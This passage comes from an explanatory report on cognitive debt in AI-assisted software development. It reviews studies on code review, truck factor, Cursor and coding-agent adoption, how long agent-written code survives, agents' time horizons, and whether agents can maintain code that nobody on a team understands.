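|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Sound structure in the code | Code | Changing the system |
| Cognitive | Shared understanding of how the system works and why | People | Predicting what a change will do |
| Intent | A written record of goals, limits and reasons | Documents, tests and other records | Keeping the system true to its purpose |

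Each debt can lead to the others. In the billing example, the unrecorded reason for the late-fee exemption is intent debt, and it leads to cognitive debt when the last person who remembers the contracts retires. A developer who needs a similar exemption may then write a second one because she is afraid to change the first, which creates technical debt. The duplicated rule makes the program harder to understand. Storey considers lost intent particularly hard to repair. A team can clean up messy code years later, but it may never recover the reason for a decision if nobody wrote it down.

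The model helps sort out what has gone wrong, but the course is weak evidence that AI was the cause. Storey made the diagnosis herself from conversations, and she had no similar teams working without AI for comparison. Inexperienced teams in a hurry have often built software they could not extend, even without AI.

### What practitioners report

Tavantzis and colleagues looked for the same problem in professional work by reviewing practitioners' writing. The accounts describe a loss of understanding that stays hidden while the software works. When somebody asks for a change or the system fails, the developers find that they can't explain code they themselves accepted. Some had begun to avoid parts of the system they no longer trusted. Others, like Storey's students, had mistaken the problem for technical debt.

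The practitioners mostly blame the amount of code. When there is too much to review in depth, reviewers read less closely. Deadlines make this worse, since reviewers can accept a change without the effort of understanding it. Several writers also blame themselves for trusting code because it looked polished.

Developers say that losing a shared understanding of a system mainly makes repairs slower and the software more fragile. One writer contrasts a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. Others report that more work falls to the few people who still know the system well, and that new colleagues take longer to settle in because nobody can explain past decisions. Some developers also describe anxiety and exhaustion.

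None of this shows how common the problem is. Tavantzis and colleagues did not count how often each complaint came up, because people who write about AI online tend to be enthusiasts or skeptics and don't represent developers in general. The accounts also aren't fully independent, since the largest number appeared in March 2026, the month after a widely read post by Storey, and many responded to it. Tavantzis and colleagues list remedies that practitioners propose, but they did not test them. The four-hour investigation is one writer's illustration rather than a measured case.

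### Putting off understanding on purpose

Some teams know they don't understand their code and carry on anyway. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents at 12 organizations. Most of the interviewees worked at large technology companies, and nearly all used such agents in their own work. One had submitted more than 100,000 lines of code in six months without writing any of them.

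Another interviewee said a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000. There was "really no way to read it," the interviewee said, and people had started to give up. A third described a backlog of changes waiting for review. The code could also be hard to follow when someone did read it. In one case, an agent had left an old version of about 1,000 lines beside the new one, so readers had to understand both.

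Because the code worked, teams put off understanding it. "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," said one interviewee, who felt there was no choice but to keep going. Another said the delay causes trouble when you want to restructure the code and have no idea where to start. Some teams responded by handing the maintenance to an agent as well. In a survey of 80 people who build such agents, 54 percent rated this as effective, the lowest figure for any of the 12 practices covered.

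These interviewees use agents more heavily than most developers, so their weeks of 20,000 lines are not typical. Their accounts suggest that developers sometimes notice the loss. Each developer may know quite well which changes she didn't read, but the team has no record of everything its members skipped. If Ana and Ben each assume the other read the payment code, both can be honest about their own gaps without realizing that neither of them read it.

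The interviewees also pointed to knowledge that an agent can't get from files. One said that when only a colleague knows why some code exists, a developer can ask them, but an agent can't. The agent may then build on a misunderstanding that a short conversation would have cleared up.

### Code review as a way of passing on knowledge

In code review, a colleague reads a proposed change before the team accepts it. The reviewer looks for mistakes, but also learns what is changing and can ask why, so at least two people should know something about the change afterwards. The author also learns what the reviewer knows about the surrounding code.

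*Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* cites studies at Google and Microsoft in which code review roughly doubled the number of files developers knew. In its own data, 79 percent of files were at risk from turnover if only authors counted as knowing a file, and the share was lower if reviewers counted too. Knowledge can also spread beyond the author and reviewer, since the reviewer may mention what she learned when she reviews someone else's change. *The upper bound of information diffusion in code review* (Dorner, Mendez and colleagues, 2023) simulated this spread at Microsoft, Spotify and Trivago and found that information could travel quickly and widely. In a later simulation, *The Capability of Code Review as a Communication Network* (2025), the best-connected participants in the Android project could reach 78 percent of the others.

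These figures are upper limits, because the simulations show how far information could travel, and people don't pass on everything they read. A developer who once reviewed a change to a file also doesn't necessarily know that file, as the survey by Krüger and others suggested. Review probably spreads knowledge only when the reviewer has time to think about the change and the author can answer questions.

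AI assistants put pressure on both. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and collected 2,590 usable survey responses at a large software company. The table shows how respondents who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-assisted coding compared review then and now. The rest of this group gave neutral answers.

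| Compared with before AI-assisted coding | More often, or agree | Less often, or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The description of the change lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |
| Authors discuss design with me less in advance | 44% | 20% |
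| Review feels less like a chance to mentor | 62% | 19% |
| Review is less valuable for maintaining my understanding of the codebase | 43% | 38% |

Written descriptions of code changes have improved, while authors have become less able to explain their changes. This may be because assistants now write many of the descriptions, though the survey didn't cover this. A good description helps a reviewer understand what a change does, but it is less help if she asks why the author didn't choose a simpler design and the author never considered one. One interviewee said authors sometimes just reply that the AI did it and they left it that way.

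Reviewers also used to adjust their effort to the author, and could read a change quickly if it came from a colleague whose code usually worked. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) points out that reviewers may no longer be able to judge from submitted code how much effort or understanding went into it. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues now felt obliged to read every change as if an intern had written it, while also having more changes to read.

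Mentoring suffers when a developer passes the reviewer's comments straight to an agent. A senior developer who used to teach colleagues through review described himself as "just a pass through back to these LLMs." Junior developers may also skip the conversation and take their questions to an assistant, as LeadDev describes. The assistant may well give a better answer, but the senior colleague never finds out what the junior developer was struggling with, and each then knows less about what the other knows.

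The last row of the table is the most direct evidence on shared understanding, and it is inconclusive. Almost as many developers disagreed as agreed that review had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase. One interviewee still called review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product" and for that reason hesitated to automate it fully. The survey also covers only one company, about 9 percent of the people invited gave usable answers, and they compared the present with their memory of the past. It supports the claim that review has become more hurried, but it does not establish that teams now understand their systems less well as a result.

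### Who answers for code that nobody understands?

Requiring a person to approve every change doesn't ensure that the person understands it. The group convened by van Heesch and colleagues at a conference in July 2026 agreed that humans must remain responsible. One participant said that the explanation for a failure should never be "the AI did it." Another took the lawyer's view: "I need one human who is accountable and who I can punish."

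One person doubted that making a single approver responsible could work for a huge system run largely by AI, because nobody would accept that arrangement. Either the AI supplier would have to pay for the damage, or the company using the AI would need enough staff to oversee the system properly. Those staff would bring back the cost that many companies hope AI will save. If a company keeps one approver and lets the rest of the team go, it still has someone to blame, but that person may be unable to prevent or explain a fault.

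Van Heesch and colleagues describe "fly-by approval," in which an agent asks for permission so many times a day that people start to click "yes" without thinking, as they do on cookie banners. The records then list a person as responsible for each decision, although nobody made it. This is the researchers' interpretation of a 90-minute discussion, and they did not observe anyone at work. Of the 18 participants who described their jobs, 12 were academics. The discussion is therefore better evidence of what worries people who think about software design than of what happens in companies.

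### Hasn't this always happened?

Copied code, unread libraries and departing colleagues left gaps in understanding long before AI assistants existed. Storey accepts that cognitive debt is old, but says it can now build up faster and is harder to detect. Some practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues go further and call it a human problem that AI only amplifies. Others call it poor engineering, which clear specifications, careful reviews and thorough tests should prevent. Storey agrees in principle, but replies that AI has made it so easy to add to a system that even disciplined teams have to hold back deliberately for their understanding to keep up.

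AI-generated code is only partly comparable to a library. A team can use a library without understanding how it works inside because other people maintain it and thousands of other users help find its faults. When an agent writes 2,000 lines for a billing system, only the team that accepted them will maintain them. Copied snippets are more similar because the team has to maintain those too, but people rarely built most of a system from them. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites an April 2026 statement by Google's chief executive that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous fall. Google's engineers approve that code, but the figure doesn't measure how well they understand it.

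When an agent's session ends, there is also nobody left to ask about the change, as *Agentic process evidence* notes. A developer who resigns usually gives notice and hands over her work, and she may answer a phone call later. This difference is easy to exaggerate, because former colleagues forget and some never return the call, whereas a team can save the full record of an agent's session and search it years later. That record would contain the instructions and the failed attempts, but not any reason the developer never gave the agent.

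Perhaps the bigger difference is that everyone knows when Ben leaves, and a manager can see from the truck factor that the team depends on him. Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that the truck factor no longer works as a warning when agents write the code, because the records still name a human author but no longer show that the person understands the file. Suppose an agent rewrites all ten files of the billing program, and the five developers each approve two of them without reading them. By the usual method, each developer is now the main author of 20 percent of the files, and any two of them cover only 40 percent. The truck factor rises from 2 to 3, so the team looks safer, although nobody knows the new code.

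Wheeler goes too far in calling the measure meaningless for such systems. In the fault-finding experiment by Oertel and others, people knew a program they had written with a chat assistant much better than one they had never seen. A developer's name on a file is therefore still some evidence that she understands it if she worked on it with an assistant, though perhaps very little if she only approved an agent's change. Wheeler admits that the measure was never exact, since people have always pasted in code they didn't understand and forgotten how their own code worked.

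He also predicts that, among systems written largely by AI, those that have a high truck factor but are poorly understood by their teams will take longer to recover from unfamiliar failures, and that more of the first attempts to fix them will fail. If the truck factor still predicts these problems as well as it did before, his argument is wrong. Nobody can test this yet, because researchers can measure how well one person understands a piece of code, but not how well a whole team understands a system.

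## Is software built with AI help harder for people to change later?

Software can become harder to change because the code gets worse, or because the people who work on it know less about it. AI assistants could cause either problem, and a team can't tell which one it has just from noticing that changes take longer.

Researchers could separate the two by giving four groups of developers the same change to make. The minutes in this table are invented.

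| Who makes the change | Code written by hand | Code written with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A newcomer | 140 | 140 |
| The developer who produced the code | 60 | 100 |

Newcomers know neither program, so any difference between the two groups of newcomers would have to come from the code. In this example, both groups take the same time. The original developers are faster than the newcomers because they already know their programs. But those who used AI need 40 minutes more than those who didn't, because they learned less about their program.

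The web game experiment by Balepur and colleagues comes closest to the bottom row, because students extended their own programs. But they did so within the hour, and those who had used an agent started from a better game. The best experiment on later maintenance compares only newcomers, and most of the other research measures only the code.

### Newcomers extending a stranger's code

In *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), 151 people, 95 percent of them professional developers, worked on a small Java web application for finding recipes. In the first phase, developers added a feature and produced 76 working solutions, 39 with an AI assistant and 37 without. Only people who already liked working with AI used an assistant, so assignment was not random.

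In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. Those who received AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and those who received handwritten code took 173. This difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.56). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code.

The quality of the finished code was also about the same. The groups averaged 8.49 and 8.44 on CodeHealth, a commercial score from 1 to 10 that drops when code contains patterns known to make it hard to read. In both groups, automated tests covered a median of 70 percent of the code.

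The experiment could have missed a medium-sized effect. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only a 57 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. The times are also imprecise, because about half of the participants took breaks and many of them estimated their working hours afterwards.

Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution, and the researchers left the rest out of the analysis of completion times. Those times therefore can't show whether AI-assisted code made more people give up. However, 40 people finished with AI-assisted code and 35 with handwritten code, so there is no sign that it did.

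### What the Bayesian analysis adds

Because the sample was small, Borg and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which starts with an assumption about which effects are plausible, called a prior. It then uses the data to update the probability of each possible effect size. They focused on code by habitual AI users, where they expected AI to make the most difference.

With a neutral prior, the researchers estimated that newcomers needed about 13 percent less time to extend code built with AI help than code built without it. The plausible range ran from 46 percent less time to 33 percent more, and the probability that AI had helped the next developer at all was 76 percent. With a pessimistic prior, that probability fell to about 38 percent. The data are too weak to settle the question because the answer depends so much on what one believed beforehand.

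The estimate for code quality was steadier. Code that a habitual AI user had started ended up about 0.1 points higher on CodeHealth, whichever prior the researchers used. The first developer's Java skill mattered more, adding about 0.16 points.

### What newcomers can't show

Everyone in the second phase was new to the code, so the experiment could not show what the first developers had failed to learn. One of the first developers, who used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, reported feeling "more like a product manager than a programmer". If that developer understood the program poorly, the problem would have appeared when they returned to change it, but the experiment did not include that step.

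The newcomers also worked alone. In a company, they could usually ask the first developer why the code looked as it did, and a developer who had delegated the work to AI might be less able to answer. The experiment excluded this help for both groups, so it isolated the effect of the code better but was less like working in a team. Borg and colleagues warn that cognitive debt may build up in organizations even if AI doesn't harm the code.

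The data come from October 2024 to January 2025. Most of the AI users worked with GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and none handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. The median AI-assisted solution added only 123 lines, compared with 166 for the median handwritten one. Four AI users added more than 2,000 lines each, one of them 10,788, but most newcomers had no extra code to read.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

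*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that looked at whole projects. It compared 806 public GitHub projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 that had no Cursor settings files but had a similar history of activity and used the same programming language. It identified adopters by their Cursor settings files and used the date of the first file as the date of adoption.

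Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much two groups change over the same period. If the adopters add 50 percent more lines per month than before while similar projects add 20 percent more, some of the adopters' growth would probably have happened anyway. The method therefore attributes to Cursor only the growth beyond that of similar projects, which is 25 percent (1.5 divided by 1.2).

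This comparison works only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without Cursor. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups' trends before adoption, which makes the assumption plausible. It would still fail if teams tended to adopt Cursor just as they were starting a big new feature, because they would have written more code that month anyway.

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected, but after two months the gain was gone. Two other changes lasted:

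| Outcome after adopting Cursor | Average change |
|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +29% |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | +30% |
| Code complexity | +42% |
| Share of duplicated lines | No significant change |
| Commits (recorded changes) per month | No significant change |

The complexity score rises with every branch and loop, and rises faster when they are nested. Both this score and the number of warnings are totals for the codebase, so they tend to go up as a project gains code. After adjusting for the size of the codebase and the pace of work, He and colleagues found no significant effect of Cursor on warnings, but a 9 percent increase in complexity. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from writing more code, though the code also became somewhat more complicated for its size.

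Many of these projects were small. The median adopter had three contributors and 209 commits. The comparison projects may also have used ChatGPT or Copilot without leaving a trace, so the study estimates the effect of adopting Cursor rather than of using any AI.

### Did the extra complexity slow later work?

He and colleagues then tested whether projects slowed down after their code became more complex. They compared each project's complexity in one month with the number of lines it added in the next, allowing for its size and its earlier pace. In their model, other things being equal,

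lines added next month are proportional to complexity^(−0.718)

If complexity doubles, the project adds 39 percent fewer lines the next month, since 2^(−0.718) is about 0.61. (The researchers write 64.5 percent, but by their own formula that is the increase if complexity halves.) If the number of warnings doubles, the project adds about a third fewer lines.

This is reasonable evidence that complex code slows people down, but the added complexity can't explain why the gain from Cursor disappeared. A 42 percent rise in complexity would cut the lines added by about 22 percent. In the same model, Cursor multiplies lines added by about 2.8, so adopters should still have added more than twice as many lines as before. He and colleagues also conclude that complexity is probably not the whole explanation, since it would have had to grow roughly fourfold to cancel the gain.

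They suspect that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and stopped using it. Projects continued to add more lines than expected in months when someone was still editing the Cursor settings, which supports this explanation. But a team that edits its settings is probably also busy with the project in other ways.

Nobody tested or questioned the developers, so these results don't show whether they understood their code less well. The fall in output has at least three possible explanations: the code became harder to work on, the developers knew it less well, or they went back to working as they had before. A drop in lines added may not be a problem if a team has finished its new features and is tidying up. The complexity score estimates how hard the code would be for any reader to understand, so it reflects maintainability rather than how well the developers know their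 own code.

### Autonomous agents

A follow-up, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), used the same method on projects that had begun to accept changes from coding agents, mostly in the spring and summer of 2025. The 401 projects where the agent was the first visible AI tool added 77 percent more lines per month on average. Another 117 had already used an AI code editor such as Cursor, and they gained almost nothing from the agent.

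Complexity rose by 35 percent in the first group and 43 percent in the second. Teams that already used AI therefore seem to have ended up with more complexity but no gain in speed. Six months after adopting agents, they were adding about 61 percent fewer lines than expected, which looks like a serious slowdown.

That last result is weak, because the researchers could match the 117 projects with only 73 others. Complexity in the 117 was also significantly higher than expected two months before they began using their first agent, so something else already made them different. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. As in the Cursor study, they had no data on what the developers understood.

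### How long agents' code lasts

If agents wrote poor code, people might soon have to replace it. The company GitClear raised this worry when it reported that developers were reverting or rewriting a growing share of new code within two weeks. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested this worry by following 648,959 lines in 215 open-source projects from the day each project accepted them until the end of 2025. It compared agents' lines with human lines in the same project.

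By the end, 28.0 percent of the agents' lines had changed or disappeared, compared with 34.5 percent of the human lines. At any given time, an agent's line was about 17 percent less likely than a human's to be the next to change. These figures give every accepted change the same weight, however many lines it added. When the researchers weighted every line equally, a few huge changes dominated the result and the difference was no longer significant. Agents' code did not change sooner than human code in either calculation.

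Rahman's team also checked why people changed the code, since agents' lines might last only because their faults take longer to appear. Bug fixes made up 35.6 percent of the later changes to agents' code and 32.5 percent of those to human code, a small difference. Rahman's team reports that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a proportionally larger difference, with a fix following within 30 days for 3.68 percent of agents' changes and 2.34 percent of human ones. Xia and Miller found that agents' code lasted about as long as human code but needed more repairs. Agents' code may need somewhat more fixing, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the studies cover different periods and count repairs differently.

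*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) tracked whole files rather than individual lines. It followed 508 files created by agents and 508 created by people in the same 100 projects for at least six months. Both groups averaged about three later changes per file. Human developers made most of the changes to the agents' files, usually to extend a feature, so people could evidently work on this code. The study did not record how long each change took them.

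How long code survives is a poor measure of how easy it is to change. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) tracked 32.5 million lines in 120 projects and found that the median line lasts 3.0 years if moved or edited lines count as surviving, but 1.3 years if they count as dead. About a quarter of the lines disappeared with their whole file or in a large deletion, which usually reflects a decision about a feature rather than a fault in the line.

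Rahman's team counted any change to a line of code as the end of its life. Gurov accepts that this suits their question of how long code stays as its author wrote it. But a line may stay the same because it is good, because nobody uses that part of the program, or because developers are afraid to touch it. Developers may also change a line often because it is easy to change.

### Was missing understanding the cause?

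Some faults introduced by AI assistants stay in software for a long time. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automatic checks on 302,600 commits by AI assistants in more than 6,000 projects. They found 484,366 problems, of which 89 percent were "code smells", patterns that work but make code harder to maintain. Of the problems they could track, 22.7 percent were still in the latest version of the code.

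That figure comes without a comparable one for human-written code, so it does not show that AI-written faults last unusually long. People did not necessarily notice and fix the other 77 percent, which include problems that disappeared when somebody deleted or rewrote the code for another reason.

Two of the cases from Liu's team show how hard it is to attribute a fault to missing understanding. In librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras, Copilot replaced a number in a test script with a named constant but never defined the constant. The script failed when it reached that line, and a maintainer added the definition more than three weeks later. A reader can spot an undefined name without knowing how the cameras work, so this looks like a bad change that reviewers missed.

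The other fault, to which an AI assistant contributed, could have let an attacker run commands on a server through hysteria2, a tool for managing network connections. A developer later removed the fault with Copilot's help. Recognizing this danger takes general knowledge of security more than knowledge of the particular system.

Knowing who or what wrote a faulty line isn't enough to show that a lack of understanding caused the failure. Suppose an AI agent changes a billing program, which then charges several hundred customers a fee that their contracts rule out. An investigator would have to find out whether the developer who approved the change knew about the contracts, and whether a colleague who did know would have stopped it. If the repair took four hours, the investigator would also need records of how much of that time the team spent working out how the program decides who pays.

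Storey's student team is closer to such a case than either fault above, but its code was also messy, so a lack of understanding may not have been the main cause of its trouble.

### More code rather than much worse code

The results look contradictory, since newcomers extended AI-assisted code without trouble while whole projects became more complex.

| Study | When and with which tools | What people worked on | Main result |
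|---|---|---|---|
| Borg and colleagues | Late 2024, mostly completion and chat | One small feature | No clear difference for the next developer |
| He and colleagues | 2024–2025, Cursor | Whole projects, over months | Brief gain in speed, lasting rise in complexity |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 2025, coding agents | Whole projects, over months | Lasting gain only without earlier AI tools, complexity up in all |
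| Rahman and colleagues | 2025, coding agents | Single accepted changes | Agents' lines changed no sooner than human ones |

The amount of code explains much of this. In the recipe experiment, everyone built the same feature, and the typical AI user wrote slightly less code than the typical developer without AI. But in real projects, people who can produce code faster also build more. The Cursor study supports this explanation: most of Cursor's effect on warnings and complexity shrank or disappeared once the researchers accounted for codebase size. Line by line, AI-assisted code from this period seems to have been about as easy to change as human code, or slightly harder, but developers using AI produced more of it.

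The type of tool probably matters too, but the studies don't compare tools on the same projects. Rahman's team found that lines of code written by Copilot and Codex lasted longer than human lines in the same project, while lines written by Devin, a more autonomous agent, did not. But Devin's changes were mostly older, and among changes accepted after mid-May 2025, its lines also lasted longer than human lines.

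Nearly all of this code also came from models that are now out of date. Newer agents may write simpler code. They can also help with the next change, which the newcomers in the recipe experiment had to make without that help. But they can make a codebase grow faster too, in which case better code would not prevent the problem the project studies found.

More code increases cognitive debt even if no developer forgets anything. Suppose a team knows its 30,000-line program well, and agents help expand it to 60,000 lines in a year. If the developers still know only the original 30,000 lines, they are unfamiliar with half of the program they must maintain.

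## Can AI agents maintain software that nobody understands?

If the agent that wrote the unfamiliar half of a program can also maintain it, the developers' ignorance may do no harm. One argument for this view is that people quickly forget files they don't keep editing, as the survey by Krüger and others suggested. Maintainers already spend much of their time relearning code, whereas an agent can reread forty files in minutes and do it again next week.

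An AI agent can also explain unfamiliar code. A new developer who wants to know what a 7 at the start of a customer number does in the billing program would once have had to trace the code or find a colleague who remembered. Now she can ask an agent, which can list every place where the program checks that digit. She learns what she needs for today's change and can forget it afterwards, because the team can look it up again.

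Rapid progress strengthens the argument. Software written in 2026 may still be running in 2036, when much better models will maintain it. Agents in 2028 may need only a morning to sort out code that today's agents can't, so a team could save money by leaving the mess alone until then. The longer the team waited, the less work it would take to clear its cognitive debt.

This works only for knowledge that is still in the files. Even a much better model can't recover a reason that nobody wrote down.

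### What agents can do in late 2026

METR tracks AI progress by models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. For the best public models, it was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimated that it doubles about every 3.6 months.

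Models did worse when METR tested their judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The 27 hours also reflect the pace of someone new to the system. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the measure is closer to what a new hire or a remote contractor can accomplish than to what a professional does in her own job. Someone who has maintained a billing system for five years might finish in an hour what takes a new hire a day. A long time horizon is good evidence that agents can do a capable newcomer's work, but weaker evidence about work that depends on knowing the system.

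OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has studied real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, covers the tasks that its researchers hand to agents, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share that agents finished without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
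| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. That code has to fit into a large system already in use, so writing it is probably closer to software maintenance than monitoring is. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better agents may not explain all of the improvement.

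Agents manage 27-hour tasks half the time in METR's tests but fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at a success rate of 80 percent, extrapolations of METR's results give task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's own data and 41 times as long as Google's. These figures measure different things. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while OpenAI's estimate counts a task as completed only if nobody had to step in. Most maintenance requests are closer to OpenAI's tasks, because they are only partly explained and depend on a particular system.

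AI models have also done worse on other real work than on the tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six recent models tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that the group expects of its employees, but the tasks did not involve maintaining software.

### Teams that no longer read everything

Interviews by Lyu and others showed that some developers already depend on code they haven't read, and OpenAI's researchers are probably in a similar position. Each had agents running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). More than two thirds had at least four agents running at once at the busiest time of a typical day. Running time is a poor measure of output, but someone who gets back even a fraction of six days' work every day can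 hardly read it all closely.

OpenAI's experience supports the optimists in one important respect. An earlier September edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers increasingly took these problems to an agent, even though finding the cause of a failure is supposed to be the task for which people most need their own understanding.

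The Rundown AI reports that the same company's researchers also criticized agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop." They evidently still thought the agents were worth using, because the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents.

OpenAI sells coding agents, and its researchers have exceptional access to them. Research code can also be short-lived. If a team deletes a script after a week-long experiment, nobody needs to know why it rounded a number down. A billing system has to be right for years, and it is much harder to find public evidence on how well such a system works when nobody reads its code.

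### Compilers and prompts

The comparison between agents and compilers applies to understanding as well as to skill. If developers can describe what they want in English, they may eventually read the generated Python as rarely as they now read machine code.

The difficulty is that a prompt leaves choices open. The definition of a programming language settles what `total = price + tax` means, so two compilers may translate it into different instructions but must produce the same total.

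The request "charge a 2 percent fee on invoices more than 30 days late" has no such definition. The 30 days could run from the invoice date or from the due date. The fee could apply to the amount before tax or after it. The program could round fractions of a cent up, down or to the nearest cent. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 different programs that all satisfy the request. The agent has to pick one, and a developer who doesn't read the code may never learn that there was a choice.

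A model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt wouldn't help, because it would still have to pick one of the twelve. A human programmer would also have to choose, but she might ask first, and she would probably remember a month later what she had decided.

Compilers and agents also differ in what developers keep. With a compiler, developers keep the source code, edit it and recompile it. With an agent, they generally keep the code it wrote and make the next change to that, leaving the prompts in old sessions. The equivalent with a compiler would be to throw away the source code and patch the machine code.

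A team could instead keep a written description of the program and have an agent rewrite the whole program from it whenever the description changes. Each rewrite could handle details the description leaves open differently, so a customer who paid a late fee of $2.39 last month might pay $2.40 for the same delay this month.

Tests and specifications can close much of this gap. Suppose the company wants to count from the due date, include tax and round down. Invoices are due after 30 days, and three tests are enough to rule out eleven of the twelve programs:

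| Test | Correct fee | Programs left |
|---|---|---|
| $100 before tax, $119 with tax, 40 days past the due date | $2.38 | 6 |
| The same invoice, 20 days past the due date | None | 3 |
| $119.80 with tax, 40 days past the due date | $2.39 | 1 |

The first test rules out programs that ignore tax, which would charge $2.00. The second rules out programs that count from the invoice date, because 50 days have passed since then. In the third, 2 percent comes to $2.396, so only a program that rounds down charges $2.39. A developer who has these tests can rely on all three rules without looking at the code.

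However, somebody had to think of the three questions. A program that passes every test in the table would still charge customers whose contracts forbid the fee, because no test includes such a customer. A person has to know about the contracts to write a test that does.

If AI agents are like compilers, people need to understand the specification instead of the code. That could leave them much less to understand, since a page of rules may stand for thousands of lines of code. But this advantage shrinks as the rules become more exact, and a specification that settled every possible question would be almost as long and as hard to understand as a program.

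### Agents that build on agents' code

Two versions of a program can pass the same tests and still differ in ways that affect the next change. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters when an agent makes that change. They used 1,377 tasks from 78 software projects. Each task consisted of a real problem, a human developer's fix, and tests to check a solution.

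The researchers first emptied the functions that each task involved, leaving only their names and inputs, and asked an agent to rewrite them. They kept the agent's version if it passed all the tests that the original code had passed but did not already solve the problem. This gave them two versions of the code, one written by people and one by an agent, that behaved the same on the tests. Finally, the same model tried to solve the original problem once from each version.

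Patel and colleagues compared four models on the 406 tasks where all four completed the first step. The counts here are calculated from the success rates they report for each type of task.

| Model | Solved from human code | Solved from agent code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 216 | 191 | −25 |
| GPT-5 | 187 | 187 | 0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 | 173 | −39 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 | 192 | −25 |

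On average, starting from agent code lowered success rates by about 5.5 percentage points. The largest drop was 13.1 points, from about 45 to 32 percent, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of harder tasks that often involve several files. The average drop was largest for refactoring (8.2 points), which is reorganizing code without changing what it does, and smallest for fixing bugs (4.1 points).

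The four models each worked on four sets of tasks, and in four of these sixteen combinations they did at least as well with agent code. GPT-5 did slightly better with it on two sets. On FeatBench, a set of tasks that add new functions, Claude did better with agent code and MiniMax did equally well. But the comparison included only 16 FeatBench tasks, so Claude's 6.2-point gain with agent code is a difference of one task, and GPT-5's 12.5-point drop, the second largest in the study, is a difference of two.

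### Why agent code was a worse starting point

Agents had sometimes changed how a function checks its inputs or handles errors. These changes were less visible than the length or complexity of the first version, but they predicted which tasks would fail, while length and complexity did not.

Suppose a function in the billing program looks up a customer's contract. If there is no contract, the human version stops the program with an error, while the agent's version returns an empty value and the program carries on. Both pass the tests, because none of them covers a missing contract. Months later, another developer adds a screen for entering customer numbers and relies on the missing-contract error to catch typing mistakes. Her screen works with the human version, but with the agent's version it accepts numbers that don't belong to any customer.

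Patel and colleagues examined 405 cases in which a model succeeded from only one of the two versions. If the agent had changed the input checks or error handling, the odds that the human version was the one that worked were 1.83 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). That is a modest effect, enough to raise an even chance to about 65 percent. When the researchers looked at individual failures, they could trace only about a fifth to such a change, and they did not find the cause of most of the others.

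The comparison also favored the human code. The tests for the second step came from the original project, so they may have required the original code's particular errors, and an agent's code could fail them even if its choices were equally sensible. The models may also have seen the original code in training. The problem with the tests is less of a flaw than it seems, because the rest of a real system also depends on undocumented behavior. An agent that replaces one function without knowing about that behavior can cause problems in another.

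No people took part in the second step, so the study doesn't show whether human developers find agent code harder to change. In the recipe experiment by Borg and others, developers didn't clearly find it harder. But the result matters for anyone who hopes to leave people out of maintenance, because the models did worse even though no human understanding was involved. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were more than a year old by December 2026, and newer models may make fewer changes of this kind.

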